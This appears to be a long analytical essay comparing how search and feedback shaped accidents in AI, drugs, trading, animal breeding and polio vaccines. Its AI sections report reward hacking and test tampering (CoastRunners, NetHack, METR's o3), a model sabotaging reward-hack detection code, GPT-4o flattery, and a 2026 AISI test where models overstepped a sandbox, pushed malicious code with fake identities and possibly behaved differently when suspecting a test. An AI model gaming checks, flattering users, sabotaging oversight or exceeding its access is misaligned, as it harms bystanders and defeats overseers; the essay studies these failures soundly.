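A robot that drops a cup gets accurate feedback almost at once, but physical trials are slow. In 2016, Google researchers had up to 14 robot arms practice picking up objects, and 800,000 attempts took about two months. A language model can make that many attempts at short mathematics problems much faster.

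Developers therefore use simulators for much of this work as well. Dharna and colleagues mention high-altitude balloons and fusion reactors as real systems that reinforcement learning has controlled. In the best-known experiments on both, engineers trained the controller mostly in a simulator and then tested it on the real equipment.

Some robots do learn from real practice. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that practice on real robots, combined with human corrections, had more than doubled the rate at which they completed some of the hardest tasks. Driverless cars mostly learn from real driving indirectly, since a car does not change its own driving software after a mistake. Waymo, for example, has described finding poor driving in records of its cars' trips, training on improved versions of it, and testing new software in simulation before release.

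### The share that comes from live use

Pretraining feedback comes from recorded data by definition, and Jackson and colleagues say simulation is still the main method for training coding models. The share of feedback that comes from live use is therefore probably small, although developers rarely publish enough to calculate it. Going by Cursor's figures, if each five-hour cycle collects five billion tokens, the company would need about 20 months to collect 15 trillion, the size of the pretraining run in the earlier example. This comparison overstates the feedback from live use, because pretraining scores every token, while a user's reaction may provide only one score for a whole session.

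The number of users is weak evidence of how much training feedback is real. OpenAI has around a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that serving them took about half of its computing power in 2025. But a conversation affects the model's parameters only if the developer turns it into training data or a score. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now reports how it allocates its computing power. A similar breakdown of training feedback by source would be much better evidence than user numbers.

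Live feedback can have a large effect even when it is a small share of the total. It usually comes last, when the model already has most of its abilities, and a modest adjustment can change how it uses them. The GPT-4o update changed how the model responded to hundreds of millions of people, though almost all of the model's knowledge came from earlier training.

Developers also read users' complaints, notice failures in live use and change the next model's training in response. This is slower than Cursor's loop, but people decide what a complaint means before the model changes.

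### Whether this counts as rich feedback

AI's feedback is arguably rich, partly because its training text gives it a great deal of secondhand feedback from the real world. A cookbook reflects the results of many failed dinners, and bug reports, court judgments and medical journals record what happened when people tried things. Users then bring the model problems from most areas of life. In software, simulation is also close to reality, because a program that runs correctly in a test environment will often run correctly elsewhere. A good enough simulator can even replace real trials during the search for a design, as it did for NASA's antenna.

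Hardly any of the feedback measures the long-term consequences of the model's own actions. Raters judge an answer before anyone acts on it, and Cursor's users typically react within an hour. If a business plan the model recommended fails three years later, nobody lowers the model's reward. Written records of other people's plans are also weak evidence of how plans turn out when millions of people adopt them on the same model's advice.

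Longer tasks may narrow the gap a little. Jackson and colleagues expect agents that work for hours to get less frequent but clearer feedback, since users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This improves fidelity but delays the feedback, and developers can't wait ten years for each round of scores.

The first answer explains well why AI systems work in so many places, but the second matters more for accidents, because training is least likely to remove harms that no score measures. Developers have to train models on short tasks and hope that what the models learn carries over to long ones, but models that have learned very different things can get the same short-run scores. A model that gives financial advice might learn to make clients better off, or to make them feel well advised. The two are hard to tell apart an hour after the conversation, and the difference may not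 show until the clients retire.

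## Experiments with trained AI and incidents in its use

A high score does not show what a model has learned, so researchers usually have to observe its behavior. In experiments, they have often found trained systems exploiting faulty scores, and longer optimization can make this worse. Deployed systems have a more mixed record. User feedback probably helped cause a well-known fault in ChatGPT, while Waymo's driverless cars, which have driven hundreds of millions of real-world miles, crash much less often than human drivers.

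### Two early failures

In 2016, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. People play it to win the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

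The fault was poor fidelity. Coverage was not a problem, because the program trained in the same game it was meant to play, and more training would only have made it better at circling.

The next year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried using human judgment instead of a ready-made score. People picked the better of two short video clips, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. In one task, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people watching. The researchers then added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This was also a problem of fidelity, because the people knew what a grasp was but had only one camera angle to judge it from.

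### How true quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the damage depends on the amount of search, which neither case shows. Asking people to rate huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the team trained other, mostly much smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against one proxy at a time and checked the results with the gold model.

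The proxy's score kept rising as optimization continued, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fitted the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in gold score was

d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning it was

d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how strongly it later declines. Both depend on the proxy. With best-of-N sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

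To see what this means in numbers of answers, take α = 1 and β = 0.2 (invented values, chosen for easy arithmetic) and use the standard formula for the divergence of best-of-N sampling:

| Answers sampled (N) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 4.44 | 0.50 |

The peak is fairly flat. Stopping at a hundred answers gives 94% of the greatest possible gain, and going as far as a million loses less than a fifth of it. The experiments went up to about 60,000 answers, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Halving β would double the gain at the peak, to 2.5, but reaching that peak would take roughly 200 billion answers. With this better proxy, more search would keep improving the results at any practical scale.

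The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even the large proxies predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, a penalty for diverging from the original model during reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not produce a better gold score at a given divergence.

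This is the clearest evidence in AI that more search can do damage by itself, because only the amount of optimization changed while the proxy and the gold model stayed the same. The damage arose partly because each proxy had learned from fairly ordinary answers, and heavy search reached answers unlike any of them. The main limitation is that the gold model is also a program, so the experiment can't show what happens when optimization finds answers that fool people, as the robot hand did.

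Dharna and colleagues recount an accident at OpenAI in which Paul Christiano's team optimized a GPT model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model steered every story toward a wedding party, whatever the opening, though the known tests all used openings from fiction. The transitions were mostly reasonable, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano's explanation was that a weak predictor of sentiment is probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding is the highest-scoring continuation of any story. Because the team had optimized so hard, a small bias in the score led the model to put a wedding in every story.

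### Better searchers find more loopholes

Another of Dharna and colleagues' cases involves an existing loophole that earlier systems had missed. NetHack is a 1987 game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. Martin Klissarov and colleagues wanted their agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Previous methods often failed at this task. The team built a reward model from a language model's judgments about what progress in the game looks like, and trained the agent on it.

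The agent succeeded 40% of the time, which was unprecedented, but it did so without going down to find the Oracle. It stayed on the first level and hunted for a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. A hallucinating player sees each monster as a different one at every step. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle.

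The check had poor fidelity because it used only what was on the screen. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance made the agent explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. If so, better search turned a harmless flaw into a serious one. A score that has worked for years with weaker systems may therefore fail with a stronger one.

The same kind of omission can occur when AI is trained to control real equipment. When researchers used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland, the controller kept the plasma stable partly by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. According to Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked the team never to do it again. Nobody had included strain in the training score, because no engineer would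 have considered using the coils that way. Specialists who understood the machine were watching the first real trials and caught the problem before anything broke. The team then removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

### Reward hacking by recent language models

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, reported rates of reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 model. It found reward hacking in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broad set of software tasks and in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, including every attempt at one of the research tasks. Typically, the model had been asked to make a program faster or more accurate, and it tampered with the measurement or copied an answer that the scoring code had already worked out.

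METR suggests the rates differed so much because the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks but generally not in the others. If so, the rate depends heavily on how a test is built, and no single figure describes the model. METR may also have missed some cases.

o3 seemed to understand what people wanted. When METR described one of the hacks and asked whether it matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. Telling it not to cheat made little difference on the task METR used to test this. The most likely explanation is poor fidelity in training, where reinforcement learning rewarded attempts that passed the tests, including some dishonest ones. This is an inference, because METR could not inspect the training.

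In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat on programming tasks changes a model in other ways. The researchers trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat. They then applied reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing ones they knew a model could exploit.

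The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its behavior also got worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in ordinary conversations but did not stop the misbehavior in longer tasks using tools.

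One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in nearly every task, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. The score and the loopholes were the same with or without this instruction, but what the model learned from them depended on whether the cheating broke a rule. Fidelity can explain the cheating, but it does not fully explain the sabotage.

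The experiment shows that this can happen but not how often, because the researchers supplied the methods of cheating and picked environments where those methods would work. Some of the best evidence on less contrived cases came in 2026, from an unplanned incident and the tests that followed it.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of the information ChatGPT had stored about each user. It also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as a new reward signal.

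In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, OpenAI said that each change had looked useful alone but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, which probably amplified the effect.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the combined score gives users' ratings a weight of w and the main signal a weight of 1 − w, training reinforces the honest answer when w is below 0.25 and the flattering one when it is above. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore be enough to reverse what the model learns from this pair, even though neither signal has changed.

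OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the other results were good. People who enjoy flattery will reward it in training and prefer it again in a trial. Scannell and Bosley describe this danger in drug research, where a second test adds little protection if it agrees closely with the first.

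The release was complete on April 25. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone for stopping their medication. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was complete roughly five days after the release began.

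Coverage was excellent because the ratings came from the people who would use the model and concerned questions they had asked it themselves. The problem was fidelity, since a click records whether an answer pleased someone at the time, whereas OpenAI wanted answers that would serve users well. In its first statement, on April 29, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

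The case contradicts the idea that feedback from the real world always makes a product safer. It is weaker evidence about how much the ratings mattered, because OpenAI released several changes at once and did not publish a comparison that left the ratings out. The case also gives some support to the optimistic view of feedback, since public complaints exposed the fault within three days. That worked because the flattery was so blatant. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might have pleased its users for years without the ratings revealing the problem.

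### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo has one of the best safety records of any AI product that can kill people. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance.

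An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also found a large difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions by city as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. San Francisco's streets may be harder for the cars, or its human drivers may crash less, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

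These records cover too few miles to show much about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so at the human rate one would expect only about three in 270 million miles. Waymo would need to drive several times as far before a difference in deaths could be convincing. Drug trials have the same difficulty detecting rare side effects.

Even so, the record is good evidence for the optimistic view. Crashes are a good measure of how well the cars drive, since avoiding them is most of what people want from a careful driver. Engineers learn of a crash at once and can study it before they change the software. Waymo also expanded city by city, which limited the harm that an undiscovered fault could do. Besides this feedback, the record may also reflect the cars' other advantages, since they have sensors that human drivers lack and never get drunk or tired.

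Waymo's driverless cars have had more difficulty on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. One had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars continued to operate on city streets. The company says there were no collisions or injuries.

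Poor coverage is the most likely explanation, since freeway closures are temporary, their layouts differ, and a car that drives mostly in cities will encounter few of them. Nobody outside Waymo can be sure, because the company has not shown which part of its software failed or how it trained that part. A low average crash rate is not strong evidence that a car can handle closures, since the car can drive well on ordinary roads for millions of miles without encountering one.

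The incident also shows that cars running the same software can all make the same mistake. If one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next will usually read them correctly, but a layout that confuses one Waymo car is likely to confuse the others, so several can end up in the same closure.

### The test at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It told each model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Some of the models went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organizations.

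AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included such actions. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project unrelated to the test and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

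The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so the incident was a near miss and not an accident by the definition used here. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on someone being vigilant.

The conditions were unusual in ways that made such behavior more likely:

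- AISI had deliberately given the models access to the internet, so they did not have to break out of anything.
- It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous computer activity, as evaluators often do to measure a model's full ability.
- Its instructions did not specifically forbid using the internet in this way.
- Some runs had configuration errors that ruled out the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack a prohibited part of the network in 7 of 10 such runs.

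In some runs, the model acted outside the test even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the errors do not fully explain its behavior. Anthropic identified four similar incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had connected it. Anthropic searched its records and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

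### What the replays showed

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so it might have made an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI by replaying the incident with simulated tools, so nothing the model did could affect a real person. They started from a summary of the model's work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

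After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when it resumed the task instead, it continued attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. The facts in the earlier additions should have led it to the same conclusion, but only the explicit prohibition reduced the attacks.

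Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the clearly invalid arguments in the model's stated reasoning always favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. For example, the model often wrote that a file of instructions for AI coding tools showed that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers call this pattern a form of motivated reasoning, but note that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what produces its behavior.

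The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions resembles the result of Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which a model behaved well in conversation but not in long tasks. It partly supports that result in a much more realistic case. It doesn't show that reward hacking during training caused the gap, because AISI had no access to the details of how Anthropic trained the model.

To find out how common the behavior was, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models on them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task:

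| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These rates come from hard cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards off, in scenarios that began after earlier attempts had failed, so they do not estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

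Some of the models also seem to have recognized that they were in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% rate may be higher than it would be with real targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported a higher rate for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier OpenAI models.

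The low rates for Anthropic's newer models have the opposite problem. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models did so much more often. Ofria's digital organisms passed a test by behaving differently during it, which he could detect only because he could measure their behavior outside the test. AISI has no comparable measurement for the newer models.

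Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with each more capable release, from 0% to 7% to 32%. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 8% with Opus 4.8 to 60% with Mythos 5 but was 1% or lower in the later models, so more search alone does not explain the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training favored completing the task, which would be poor fidelity if the score ignored harm to bystanders. They also suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may not have carried over from answering questions to long, difficult tasks, which would be poor coverage. They describe their evidence for the role of training as relatively indirect.

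Models can also have an attack rate of zero for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 did not attack, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 in the runs where it did not attack. For those two models, greater ability could remove the obstacles and raise the rate, even if their training got no worse.

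## Whether AI is alone in combining heavy search with rich feedback

Of the five fields, AI combines the most search with the broadest feedback. Beyond these fields, selective breeding, markets and natural evolution also search for long periods in the real world, with very mixed results. In all these cases, the size of an accident depended at least as much on how far the product could spread and whether anyone could stop it as on how it was found.

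### The five fields side by side

| Field | Amount of search | Fidelity | Coverage | Delay | Worst recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithms in simulation | 10⁵ to 10⁶ trials in a long run | Varies, often poor | Narrow | Seconds or less | Wasted work and false results |
| Evolved hardware | About 250,000 trials for Thompson's circuit | High | Very narrow | Seconds | None known |
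| Drug discovery | Up to 10¹⁵ compounds by computer, but about 8 in people per approved drug | Poor in early tests, high in late trials | Moderate | Days in the laboratory, years in trials | Over 10,000 children harmed by thalidomide; perhaps 50,000 deaths from heart drugs |
| Algorithmic trading | Thousands of backtests or more | High for the firm's profit, none for harm to others | Past prices, then live markets | Seconds to years | Fund losses of up to 30% in August 2007; probable overcharging by pricing programs |
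| AI | About 10²⁶ operations | High for checkable tasks, lower for ratings | Very broad, except for long-term effects | Usually under a day | Deaths in road crashes |

The figures for Thompson's trials and for drugs tested in people come from records, but those for AI's training computation and the number of backtests are rough estimates. The fidelity and coverage entries are judgments. Fidelity could in principle be measured as a correlation between score and true value, but nobody has comparable correlations for all five fields.

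The harm column mixes counts, such as doctors' count of the thalidomide children, with extrapolations, such as the figure for heart drugs. It omits Knight Capital's loss because people wrote the program that caused it without search. The entry for AI is probably too low because some of the harm is hard to trace. Nobody doubted that an Uber test car had hit the pedestrian it killed in 2018, but harm from software that chooses what people see is much less obvious. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that critics blame social media's recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but that the research is still inconclusive.

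Of the five technologies, drugs did the most recorded harm, even though they go through the most careful testing. Millions of people take them, while hardly anyone depends on an evolved circuit. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the number of people exposed matches the recorded harm better than either the amount of search or the richness of feedback does.

Whether AI is the only one of the five to combine search and feedback depends on what "combine" means. Drug developers and traders have both, but they do most of their searching before they test anything on people or in live markets. Most AI training is similar, because it uses records and simulations. Cursor's coding model is an exception, because its search and real-world feedback are part of the same loop, as they are in animal breeding.

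### Hens and bees

Breeders mate the animals with the best records, usually without knowing which genes they are choosing. Their feedback is good because they measure a whole working animal, often in the surroundings where its offspring will live.

The score a breeder uses can still leave something out. Hens in a shared cage can injure and kill one another by pecking, but a breeder who selects the best individual layers ignores whether a hen harms her cagemates. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, that scored families instead. Each cage held the offspring of one rooster, and Muir kept or rejected the whole group.

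Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as for unselected hens living alone (9.1%). Eggs per hen placed in the cages rose from 91 to 237. Most of that increase came from hens living longer, as average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, while the rate of laying rose from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hen-days. The unselected hens lived in single cages, so better management of the shared cages could explain part of the improvement, but it is hard to attribute such a large fall in mortality over four generations to management alone.

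Like the pricing programs that learned to collude, individual selection scores each candidate without counting its effect on others. Muir corrected this fault by changing what he scored, without having to search less or know which genes made hens peck. He also had a good reason to correct it, because a farmer loses money on every dead hen, whereas a petrol station doesn't lose money by overcharging.

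Breeding did more damage when the animals escaped. In 1956, the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African queen bees to Brazil, whose government wanted a bee that would produce more honey in the tropics. According to *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon*, a local beekeeper removed the screens that kept the queens in their hives, and 26 queens left with small swarms. eXtension's *Africanized Bees* says the release was not simply an accident, because Kerr also distributed hybrid bees to beekeepers.

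The hybrids spread across nearly all of the Americas in less than 40 years. *Massive envenomations by bees in French Guiana* reports that up to half of a colony may help defend the hive, compared with a tenth for European bees, and cites more than 400 deaths in Venezuela in 15 years. *Bee Updated* gives 66,283 recorded bee-sting cases in Brazil from 2001 to 2012. *Temporal trend and epidemiological profile of accidents involving venomous animals in Brazil* cites a death rate of 0.3% to 0.4% for the same years, which implies roughly 200 to 265 deaths. Some of those who died probably had allergic reactions that any honey bee could have caused.

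Selection for honey doesn't seem to have made the bees aggressive. Morse, in *Killer Bees*, says that the African stock escaped before the breeding project was complete, and that the hybrids became the basis of a successful Brazilian beekeeping industry. The accident grew so large because bees reproduce on their own, and no one could stop them by cutting off a supply.

### A vaccine that went on evolving

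Albert Sabin developed the oral polio vaccine by repeatedly growing live poliovirus in the laboratory and picking strains that did little damage to the nervous systems of monkeys. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) credits the vaccine with a key role in reducing paralytic polio by more than 99.9% since 1988.

The weakened virus multiplies in the gut and can pass to other people, which helps to immunize them. Sabin selected the virus for harmlessness, but as it multiplies and spreads in people, natural selection favors the variants that do so best, and some of these regain the ability to paralyze. *Advances and challenges in poliomyelitis vaccines* cites an estimate of 498 cases of paralysis a year worldwide among recipients and their contacts, with a range of 255 to 1,018. The virus can also circulate in a poorly immunized community until it behaves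 much like wild polio.

Wild type 2 poliovirus, one of three types, had disappeared by 1999, so the type 2 vaccine strain seemed to be doing more harm than good. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories withdrew it within two weeks. Early evaluators called the operation a success. But vaccine-derived virus was still circulating undetected in some places, and fewer children had immunity to it over time. Over the next eight years, the virus paralyzed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, about ten times as many as in a similar period before the withdrawal. Responding to the outbreaks cost more than $1.8 billion. Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame responses that were too small and too slow, and leaders who failed to recognize how serious the problem had become.

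The live vaccine that health workers used to stop outbreaks could also start new ones. da Silva Candido, Dellicour and colleagues (2025), in *Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns of wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus spread*, studied 75 outbreaks up to September 2023 and linked only six to a newer vaccine that scientists had engineered to be more stable. The newer vaccine had been in use only since 2021, so it had had less time to start outbreaks, but it seems to have reduced the number of new ones, although existing outbreaks continued. Type 2 cases peaked at 1,082 in 2020, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*, and there were still 449 in 2024, according to *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication*.

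Feedback was plentiful in this case. Laboratories could tell vaccine-derived virus from wild virus, and experts understood the danger before the withdrawal, but they lacked a quick way to act on what they knew. The case is therefore evidence that rich feedback is not enough to make a product safe, although the vaccine prevented far more paralysis than it caused.

Most AI models keep the same parameters after release, so in this respect they resemble an ordinary drug more than a live vaccine. Cursor's model keeps changing, but the company can go back to an older version.

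### Companies and natural evolution

Katja Grace offers companies as a counterexample in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The argument Grace criticizes is that AI systems will pursue goals that differ from what people want and will be capable enough to take control. Much of this is already true of large companies. They seek revenue, can do things no individual could, and gather money and influence, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. Grace says the argument proves too much, because if it works for AI, it also implies that companies threaten humanity's survival.

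Companies also combine heavy search with rich feedback to a fair degree. Millions of them make real profits or losses, and those that keep losing money close. But founders design their companies and managers keep redesigning them, so blind selection shapes companies much less than one might expect from the number of firms.

Narayanan and Kapoor list garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation as industries where competition led companies to neglect safety because other people bore the consequences. Regulation largely fixed this. Tobacco still kills millions of people a year, but much of that harm was not accidental, because cigarette makers knew of the danger for decades.

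One reply to Grace is that companies consist of people, who can refuse to do something terrible or tell a journalist about it. A reader's comment on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, another posting of the essay, adds that an AI system would have no such difficulty coordinating with itself. Grace anticipates this kind of reply and answers, rightly it seems, that the argument about AI must then mention these differences explicitly. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects instead to using corporations as the example, since governments are the most powerful human organizations and the largest AI risks should come from the most powerful systems. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that a slightly different version of the argument avoids many of Grace's objections. None of these replies answers Grace's objections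 to the simpler claim that anything capable, goal-directed and selected by an imperfect score will be catastrophic.

Natural evolution also combines heavy search with rich feedback. It has involved far more search than AI, and all of its feedback comes from organisms living and dying in the real world. Most of the resulting species do people no harm, but smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. Smallpox was not an accident in the sense used here, because evolution has no maker with a purpose. AI may be the only case of heavy search with rich feedback in which people deliberately make a product and complete so much of the search in months.

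### Complexity and coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow explained accidents by two different properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. *Tight coupling* means that one failure quickly leads to another, leaving little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so confusion in one department seldom stops the others, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought such systems would eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators were.

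Safety equipment can make an accident worse. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, during which conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. The paper raises the concern that an AI system built to explain its own failures could mislead people in the same way.

Perrow's theory explains the market accidents better than the two axes do. The crash of May 2010 and Knight's loss both involved tight coupling, and neither required heavy search. The theory explains thalidomide less well. A human body is complex, but one patient's reaction doesn't set off another's, and the harm was enormous because so many people took the drug. A contagious vaccine strain, by contrast, does link one patient to the next.

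For AI, coupling depends mostly on how people use a model. A bad recipe from a chatbot usually spoils only one meal, but if the same model runs thousands of agents that install software and respond to one another, a mistake could spread much further before anyone notices.

Some organizations run dangerous systems for many years without a major accident, which seems to contradict Perrow. Researchers who study them find constant training, backup equipment, and staff who can make decisions on the spot. These organizations also limit how much they learn by trial and error, which is nearly the opposite of how developers train AI. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two views. A long safety record can make an accident more likely, because people become complacent and their everyday practice slowly departs from the written procedure. When an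 emergency then requires everyone to work closely together, they no longer can.

A machine that learns as it runs can deteriorate in a similar way. Williams and Yampolskiy mention adaptive controllers that caused trouble in the 1970s and 1980s. These adjusted their own settings according to how the equipment responded. While everything ran smoothly, the signals contained too little information to determine the right settings, so the settings drifted until the controller suddenly began to swing back and forth. The swings supplied the missing information, the controller corrected itself, and the swinging stopped. This behavior was a surprise even though engineers had designed the controllers.

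Some researchers go further than Perrow and group neural networks with traffic, ecosystems and economies as systems whose parts respond to each other and to attempts at control. When a city widens a road to reduce congestion, the extra space attracts more drivers. Too small a dose of antibiotics leaves the most resistant bacteria alive to multiply. By analogy, developers who start with weak supervision and improve it gradually could teach a model to deceive slightly better at each step. This is a good reason to supervise well from the beginning and to avoid relying on copies of a single model everywhere.

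The argument is weaker evidence that AI will escape control. It is partly circular, since people often call a system complex because it is hard to control. Many of its examples also involve a single attempt, and cities and doctors can learn from the first failure. The parts of most neural networks stop adapting when training ends, although the people who use and develop them continue to adapt.

### Other differences between the products

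Five more properties could plausibly affect accidents. These entries are judgments about typical products, and individual ones vary.

| Product | Acts without a person deciding | Adapts after release | Does many kinds of task | Same version in wide use | Needs outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products of genetic algorithms | Sometimes | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Evolved circuits | Yes | Rarely | No | No | No |
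| Drugs | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trading programs | Yes | Sometimes | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| AI models | Increasingly | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Africanized bees | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Oral polio vaccine | Spreads by itself | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Companies | No, people decide | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |

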